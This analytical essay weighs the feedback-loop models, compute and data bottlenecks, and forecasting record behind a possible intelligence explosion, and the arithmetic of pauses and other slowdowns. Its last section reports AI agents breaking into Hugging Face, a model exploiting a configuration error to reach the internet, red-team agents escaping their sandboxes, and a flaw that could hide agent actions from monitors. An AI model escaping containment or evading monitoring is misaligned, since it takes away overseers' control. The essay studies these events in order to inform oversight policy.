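### Whether the loop could pass 1

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration today could become strong enough if AI takes over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks what would happen if recent trends continued while the numbers of human researchers and chips stayed fixed.

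Tadepalli's model drops an assumption in Jones's model, that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (capability) from the amount of research that a given amount of computing yields on those tasks (efficiency).

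An intelligence explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do to grow fast enough. If AI becomes very efficient but can't learn the remaining tasks, the speed at which people do those tasks limits progress. If AI learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates that each year, efficiency improvements in software multiply the work a chip can do by about 2.5, while research staff grow by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the required 1.

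He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to additional computing, and arrives at a figure of 3.45. Again, anything above 1 is enough to sustain acceleration.

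Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the ranges he chose. The most important uncertainty was how fast efficiency grows. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

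Tadepalli's capability figure of 3.45 looks less secure than its size suggests. It depends on two assumptions: that the length of a research task determines whether AI can do it, and that METR's tasks are typical of AI research. On his inputs, the share of work that needs people should fall by about 65% in five months. Anthropic's index, which offers a rough check, shows that the share at Anthropic fell by about a quarter, from 99% to 74%. Putting that rate into his formula gives a little under 1 instead of 3.45. The comparison is imperfect, because the index counts work that AI already leads and the models may be capable of more. Still, capability may be a close call as well as efficiency.

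Chan and colleagues start from the point when AI can do all the research. They estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. Such a jump could cause a burst of progress even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain it.

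To see how quickly progress might accelerate afterwards, they averaged estimates for three fields of AI research, which gave a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine take 17 months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth takes about five weeks.

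The calculation ignores shortages of computing and data, and it uses a *λ* above the maximum of 1 that Jones's model allows. Lowering *λ* to 1 while keeping the same ratio to *β* lengthens the 17 months only to about 23. The uncertainty in the ratio is a more serious problem, because in two of the three fields the 90% range included values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when computing grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computing.

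### Computing as a bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a larger automated workforce needs more experiments, the number of chips will limit progress no matter how many AI researchers a company runs.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between computing and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If the companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, that suggests one can substitute for the other. The paper measures this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of computing to researchers rises when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. An elasticity above 1 means the two are substitutes, while an elasticity near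 0 means that adding one is useless without more of the other.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity at 2.58, which would allow an explosion. They then considered that researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, not just computing in general. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An explosion without more chips would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

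The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to work other than final training runs. If that is right, the assumed ratio was far too low, at least for OpenAI.

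AI researchers might get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size carried over to the largest models, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. That would be a large one-time gain. To keep accelerating, the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models behave from small ones. Better algorithms alone wouldn't help, because they reduce the computation needed for small experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

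A related doubt is whether better algorithms help without ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some improvements therefore seem to help only when there is enough compute to use them. In an extreme case, capability might equal training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With training compute fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes models ten times as capable, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

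This would weaken the calculation of the loop's strength, which assumes that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does. But researchers may have found improvements for large models because they were building large models. If chips became scarce, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that do more with small training runs.

AI progress could continue even if computing is a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. More capable models also bring in revenue that pays for chips. But if progress is limited by computing, its pace depends on factories, electricity and investors, and better software alone could not cause rapid acceleration within months.

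### Data and the narrowness of the gains

Data could limit progress too. Chan and colleagues report a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning depends less on such text. It suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change some code and see whether training gets faster, but it is less suited to biology, where experiments are slow.

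Because of this difference, AI research could accelerate while little else does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue. AI might become superhuman at optimising code while remaining mediocre at work whose results nobody can score quickly. A breakthrough in narrow research could still spread to other work, for instance if agents discovered how to make models learn new tasks from very few examples.

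The loop may also improve only some of the algorithms. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing for that process to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stall until AI or people learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and anyone relying on a short series of measurements could easily mistake one for the start of an intelligence explosion.

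### Why the length of each turn matters

Ord instead asks how fast the loop could go if nothing weakened it. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI immediately began work on an even better one. In practice, engineers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute, and the time this takes is the loop's generation time.

Ord proves that a loop with a fixed generation time cannot produce singular growth, where capability becomes infinite by a finite date, however large each gain is. Only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. The same holds if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum above zero.

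Both loops in the table start with a capability of 1. The loop with a fixed generation time takes a year per turn, and each turn adds the square of its current capability. The loop with a shrinking generation time adds 1 per turn, but its first turn takes half a year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before.

| Turns completed | Fixed generation time: year | Capability | Shrinking generation time: year | Capability |
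|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 0.875 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,806 | 0.938 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,263,442 | 0.969 | 6 |

After five turns, the loop with a fixed generation time is far ahead, but its capability remains finite on every future date. The other loop completes infinitely many turns before the end of the first year, so its capability passes every finite level by then. Without the wait between turns, the fixed loop's capability would grow continuously at a rate equal to its square, and it too would reach infinity after one year.

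Real generation times can't shrink to zero. Replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades, and training a leading model can take three months or more. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI good at research, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

Ruling out singular growth isn't very reassuring, though. If the generation time stopped falling at three months and each generation doubled capability, AI would then become about a thousand times as capable in two and a half years. In the table's fixed loop, capability rises from 1 to over three million in five years.

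Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might have four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

For example, capability might take a year to double at first, then nine months, then six, then four, and then double every three months until it neared the ceiling. Steady doubling, acceleration and flattening could therefore each describe the same curve at different times. Physics might set the ceiling, but a lack of training data or the limits of neural networks could stop growth much earlier. The ceiling may not be far above the human level, and it may differ from one intelligence explosion to another.

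Ord's analysis also implies that measurements of the loop can give only limited evidence about an explosion. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be super-exponential, but it wouldn't show that singular growth had begun. Finding that the loop's strength exceeds 1 over some range wouldn't show that it will stay above 1, because that depends on levels of capability nobody has yet observed. Ord still counts such a finding as evidence for an explosion, but he would also look at whether the strength is rising and how much further companies can shorten each turn.

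## Whether the speed of the transition can be anticipated

Anyone preparing for machines to surpass human intelligence would want to know when it will happen, how long the transition will take and where growth will stop. Forecasters have mostly tried to predict the date, which is little guide to the speed. Two people who both expect machines to match the best experts in 2035 may disagree about whether machines will take ten years or a few weeks to get there from an ordinary person's level. Modis is one of the few who have tried to predict where growth will stop, and several of the limits he predicted turned out far too low.

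### The record of past predictions

In 1965, Good judged that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. In a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it.

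| Forecaster | Prediction | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1970s | Engineers could match the brain's computing power within ten years | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, or 2030 at the latest | Missed 2023; 2030 still open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Home computers match the brain's computing power before 2030 | Roughly right, on his estimate of the brain |
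| Moravec, 1998 | Machines match people at everything by about 2048 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 buys the brain's computing power around 2023 | Wrong by a factor of hundreds, on his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computers pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 | Passed in short tests; longer ones open |

Both hardware forecasts can be checked against a $2,000 graphics card that Nvidia began selling in January 2025, which does about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. If each operation counts as an instruction, the card matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, at twice the price he forecast and five years early. Kurzweil's estimate was 200 times higher, so $1,000 still bought only about 1/400 of the computing power he expected, although AI programs can use less precise arithmetic that runs much faster.

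Moravec therefore forecast the growth of computing power well, but that wasn't enough to predict when machines would pass people, since a home computer with that card can't do most of what a person can.

Whether Kurzweil's Turing test prediction has come true depends on the length of the test. In a 2025 experiment, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 73% of the time they judged the model to be the human. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor about the prediction requires two-hour interviews.

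### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the website Metaculus combines predictions from its users. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its dates in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

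| Source | Event | Central date | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Expected impact of AI has risen |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Expected impact has risen more |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 13 years earlier than in 2022 |
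| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test and assembles a model car, among other tasks | 2032 | Decades earlier than in 2020 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | Earlier |

The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gives a 25% chance that this happens before 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens before 2065. Combining these figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

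Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked the researchers it surveyed about machines taking over every occupation, instead of every task, the central date moved from 2047 to 2116. The two events are so similar that most of the 69-year gap must come from how people think about the questions.

According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means a system good enough that a company with it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

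In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the research speed-up from AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's assessment of the company. These estimates don't contradict each other, because the first combined many kinds of prediction and the second covers research at a single company. But the new measurement from that one company was enough to change the whole group's forecast.

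In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complains that people changed their minds only when METR confirmed what the companies had been reporting for months.

A simple model from the August update shows how much such dates depend on estimates of how far AI already speeds up engineers. The model assumes that the gain in engineers' speed from AI grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1, and that this gain doubles every five months. He equates an automated coder with a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Reaching that takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. If engineers are now only 1.2 times as fast, the date moves to 2029. If they are four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it moves to autumn 2027, about twenty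 months earlier than in the 1.2 case.

### Which recent forecasts were too slow

AI test scores have often risen faster than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

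In the institute's 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. If the chance were the same each year until it happened, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year.

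In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated argument about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said the problem appeared to be settled but that its evaluation would take time. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven prize problems. One early success counts in favour of forecasters who expected faster progress, though it doesn't refute a 60% estimate.

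Forecasting is another example. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human standard by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about world events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that this account differed greatly from the full report. But by November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that specialised AI forecasters already equalled or beat the best people on standard questions.

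Predictions about AI at work have tended to be too optimistic. Naam estimated that real research work at OpenAI lagged behind both *AI 2027* and METR's trend. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability at about 6%. A forecaster can therefore underestimate progress on tests while overestimating its consequences, and when machines overtake people depends on both.

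### Why foresight is hard

People underestimate compounding. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but about two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of that. Later researchers found similar errors when households estimated the growth of savings and when Americans judged the spread of coronavirus in 2020.

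This bias doesn't fully explain the experts' slow forecasts. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate. The experts seem to have compounded correctly but used the old rate, although results from newer models suggested a doubling time of about four months. Their longer forecasts are harder to explain this way. The median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Even if "by 2030" means the start of that year, the implied doubling time is about 18 months. The experts may have expected growth to slow sharply, or they may have relied on intuition.

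Early data also barely reveal a ceiling. On a logistic curve with capability *A* and ceiling *K*, the percentage growth rate is

*k*(1 − *A*/*K*)

When the quantity reaches 5% of its ceiling, this growth rate has fallen by only 5%. A doubling time that began at four months is then about six days longer, a smaller change than the differences between published estimates of METR's recent doubling time, which are measured in weeks. Seventeen months later, the quantity has reached half its ceiling and its doubling time is eight months. The slowdown is obvious by then, but less than one doubling remains before the ceiling.

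Estimates of a ceiling can be very misleading. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out. Since an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, the ceiling should be at most about twice GPT-5's horizon, or about seven hours on METR's larger set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the same month the paper appeared.

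The S-curve had matched the earlier data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But it had an extra adjustable number. Ge and colleagues also measured errors in minutes, not on a logarithmic scale, so a few recent models largely determined the result. They used the curve to warn that forecasts are fragile and did not offer it as their own forecast.

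They also built a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for the reasoning that companies later trained into them. Like Kurzweil's chain of technologies, the combined curve can look exponential for years, but no one can tell from past data whether another technology will arrive to sustain the growth. The model put the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026, but by then METR's tasks had become too easy to test the model.

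Data from a limited period can't show whether growth will become singular either. The time to reach infinity is the total time spent at every level of capability, including all the levels nobody has reached. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a running test of whether a 1% rise in capability makes progress more than 1% faster. But suppose progress follows an equation that Ord discusses:

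d*A*/d*t* = *A* ln *A*

A 1% rise in capability then always speeds up progress by more than 1% (about 1.14% when *A* is 1,000 and 1.07% when *A* is a million). But capability never reaches infinity, so an observer who correctly saw that progress was accelerating could still be wrong to predict a singularity.

The growth of world population, for example, had accelerated for two thousand years with no sign that the acceleration was about to end. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to data from that period and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, the growth rate peaked later that decade at about 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%. The population on 13 November 2026 was a little over 8 billion.

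Chance adds further uncertainty. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models research as a series of improvements that arrive at random times, but more often as capability rises. It uses Chan and colleagues' estimates of *λ* and *β*, with an initial doubling time of about four and a half months. If each improvement doubles capability, capability in the model becomes infinite after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months.

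Even for a forecaster who knows every parameter of the model exactly, the 90% range for when the model reaches infinity shrinks only in proportion to the time left. When the expected doubling time has fallen to one month, the remaining time is 4.2 months on average, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 months.

The more important problem is that nobody knows the parameters. Li and colleagues took a published range for the ratio *λ*/*β*, from 0.73 to 2.09, and turned it into a probability distribution. On these illustrative figures, there is a 74% chance that the ratio exceeds 1 and growth becomes singular. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 7% chance of waiting more than ten years, because growth takes very long to become singular when the ratio is only just above 1.

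### What could give warning

Smooth trends have still been useful over short periods. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score at Epoch AI's rate of 15 ECI points a year gave about 166 for the best model thirteen months later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

METR's original seven-month doubling time was less accurate because it was based mostly on models released before growth sped up. Extrapolating at that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in February 2025 gives a little over three hours a year later, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12. Extrapolation works for perhaps a year if the growth rate stays the same, so advance warning depends on anticipating changes in that rate.

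A slowdown caused by a shortage of computing power would probably be visible early, since companies plan data centres years ahead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If the growth rate of computing power halved, a doubling time of four months would become eight months. The paper applies this rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030. But the rule would fail in the case people most want to foresee, in which AI starts to improve its own software without needing more chips.

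A falling generation time would be one sign of such a change. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report this figure, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. No leading company regularly publishes it. Release dates are a poor substitute, because companies can hold back a finished model or use it internally for months before releasing it.

Another sign would be each gain in capability adding more research than before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each ECI point adds about 9%, below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but it has to rely on Anthropic engineers' estimates of their own speed. For better evidence, the paper recommends that companies publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

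The share of research done without people is the best reported of these signs. Anthropic publishes its R&D Automation Index, and OpenAI reports how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths. Li and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But running time doesn't measure how much research the agents do, and each company chooses its own definitions and judges its own results. The Random Archivist writes in *2027*, a personal newsletter, that OpenAI also classed its model Astra 6.2 as "High" in AI self-improvement in November. Such a category gives less warning than a regularly updated figure, because it doesn't show how quickly the company is approaching the next level.

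Other measures also have gaps. OpenAI has published its models' errors in predicting text and, as Zvi reports, asked other companies to do the same. METR's assessment of Anthropic provides an outside judgment, but only of one company at one time. As *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes, METR's public chart stopped in May, so it does not cover the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic both reported rapid automation of their research.

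AI may improve the forecasts, but choosing how to prepare depends on answering conditional questions, such as how fast AI would progress if the supply of chips fell by half. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI forecasters much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts it consulted thought AI had improved since then but still trailed the best superforecasters.

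Even perfect records would take time to reveal an acceleration. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and must decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement adds 1% to capability, the observer needs to see 130 of them. That takes between six and seven months and leaves about ten months before capability becomes infinite in the model. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs to see nine, which takes 17 months and leaves less than two. Companies' internal records of small improvements could therefore give much earlier warning than occasional releases of much better AI models.

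Suppose, in this model, that each improvement doubles capability and a response takes a year to prepare. To have a 95% chance of finishing in time, people would have to start preparing while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' illustration starts with a shorter doubling time, so in that case people would need to start before AI had taken over all the research.

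## Whether the speed of the transition can be controlled

If warnings are likely to come late, developers and governments could try to gain time by slowing AI progress. How much time they gain depends on when they start and whether their rivals slow down too.

### The arithmetic of slowing down

Suppose machines are three doublings below the human level on some agreed scale, and each doubling takes four months. They reach the human level in 12 months. If all developers stop for six months and then resume at the same pace, machines reach it in 18 months. If developers halve the growth rate instead, each doubling takes eight months and machines reach it in 24 months.

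A six-month pause adds six months whenever it begins, while halving the growth rate doubles the time left and so adds less the later it begins. Once machines are one doubling away from human intelligence, the pause adds more time than halving the growth rate.

| Policy | Months to human level from three doublings away | Months from one doubling away |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 | 4 |
| Six-month pause | 18 | 10 |
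| Six-month pause while chips and ideas pile up | 14 | 6 |
| Half the growth rate | 24 | 8 |

Chips and ideas can pile up during a pause in training because factories keep making chips and researchers keep thinking of improvements. At the old pace, machines would have advanced by 1.5 doublings in six months. The table assumes that two-thirds of this progress, or one doubling, becomes usable as soon as training restarts. Machines that were three doublings away from the human level then have two left, so the pause delays their arrival there by two months instead of six. Machines that were one doubling away jump straight to the human level, and nobody sees the stages in between. In practice, the jump would take at least as long as the next training run. Safety researchers could still use the six months to study models that weren't changing.

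Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks developers can still learn a lot from these models. In an essay quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making AI behave as intended. With 12 months left, gaining one year would require halving the growth rate, and gaining two would require cutting it to a third.

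Slowing growth adds far more time if it's done before AI takes over research than if it's done after. In Chan and colleagues' illustration, nine doublings, each shorter than the last, take 17 months. Halving the growth rate at the start adds another 17 months, but halving it after five doublings adds only about three. If a government then needed two months to agree on the slowdown, two of the remaining four doublings would happen before it acted. If a pause stopped training but let AIs keep doing research, ideas would also accumulate faster than they do with human researchers.

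There is still a case for saving a pause until late in AI development. A six-month pause gives researchers the same amount of time whenever it begins, and later AI systems would be more informative to study and better at helping with safety research. But developers would have to stop within a window of a few weeks, while relying on help from the systems they were worried about.

### What each kind of limit acts on

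Limits on training compute restrict the supply of chips or the size of training runs. They are probably the easiest limits to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. Tadepalli estimated that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If that is right and software kept improving at the same pace, freezing the supply of computing would lengthen a four-month doubling time to almost nine months, and three doublings would take 26 months. Software progress might also slow if the shortage of computing held back research.

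Export controls apply this limit to one country's rivals, so they affect who is ahead more than how fast the leader moves. They can also encourage a rival to make its own chips. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump wants to sell China only older chips, but he conceded that if America doesn't sell chips, "they'll make them themselves."

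Governments could also restrict the use of AI in AI research, which would weaken the feedback loop directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes research that AI could do from research it actually does, because regulation could keep people in jobs that machines could do. On the paper's figures, the loop eventually makes each unit of outside research effort 2.3 times as effective, so removing it would cut long-run algorithmic progress by more than half. A restriction would be hard to enforce, because AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and there is no clear line between fixing a program and designing an experiment.

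Requiring a safety case for each generation would lengthen the generation time. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. If each generation takes four months and reviewing the safety case adds one, growth slows by a fifth. If automation later cuts the four months to one, the same review halves the growth rate. A fixed review period is therefore unusually well suited to slowing an intelligence explosion, because its effect increases as the rest of the loop gets faster. It would also rule out singular growth by setting a minimum generation time.

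Developers might respond by packing more improvement into each generation. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. The possible restrictions he lists include enforced pauses at particular levels of capability and limits on how much capability may rise in a month.

A monthly speed limit would directly cap the growth rate. Doubling every four months means growing by about 19% a month, so a limit of 9% would roughly double the time left. But regulators would need a measure that everyone trusted to within a few percent, and when METR switched to a larger set of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon changed by 56%. The limit would also have to cover models that companies use internally, or it would slow only publicly released models.

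Reporting generation times, as Ord proposes, would help inspectors check whether a review period or a speed limit was working and judge how quickly they had to act, but it wouldn't slow the transition by itself.

### Why a lead limits what one company can do

Agreements between rivals matter because a company that slows down alone can delay the transition only by as much as its lead. Suppose the leader is 12 months from human-level machine intelligence and its nearest rival is four months behind. If the leader pauses for six months, it gets there after 18 months, but the rival gets there after 16. The transition is delayed by only four months, and the leader has lost its lead. A longer pause by the leader alone would not add to the delay. If both companies pause for six months, the transition is delayed by the full six months.

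A lead also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. A four-month lead makes the leader's AI twice as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every four months, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all contest more likely. The pressure not to pause alone would then be greatest when a pause would be most useful.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February, it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change makes sense if a more careless company would otherwise take the lead. But if two equally matched companies both followed this rule, neither would pause,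 however worried they were.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026 without waiting for anyone else. In July, its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company first stopped running its strongest models in research that let them execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its defences.

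OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models would behave. This resembled an informal safety case, except that OpenAI judged the evidence itself. The hold ended on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The delays were short. Even if all progress had stopped for two weeks, OpenAI's models would have been only about 8% less capable than they would otherwise have been, assuming their capability doubles every four months. In fact, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work all continued.

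The new monitoring may be a larger burden in the long run. OpenAI's automated monitors check its models for attempts to steal data or evade safeguards, and use roughly 20% as much computing as the activity they watch. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of one of the most serious alerts. But a burden that stays at a constant percentage doesn't reduce the growth rate. If monitoring added 20% to all of a company's computing needs while its computing supply grew 3.3-fold a year, the company would fall less than two months behind where it would otherwise have been, then grow as fast as before.

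Anthropic also paused some of its training after incidents involving its own models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time pausing training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said its monitors would have made this hard to hide. It fixed the flaws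 and resumed training on 1 October.

Outsiders had no say in whether OpenAI's repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

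These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop alone for days or weeks to repair something specific. They are little evidence of whether it would stay slow for a year with nothing obviously broken. In each case the company had just lost control of some of its own systems, which gave it a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and it started again once it thought the problem was fixed. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop whenever it can't make a system safe enough, but OpenAI itself decides when that condition is met.

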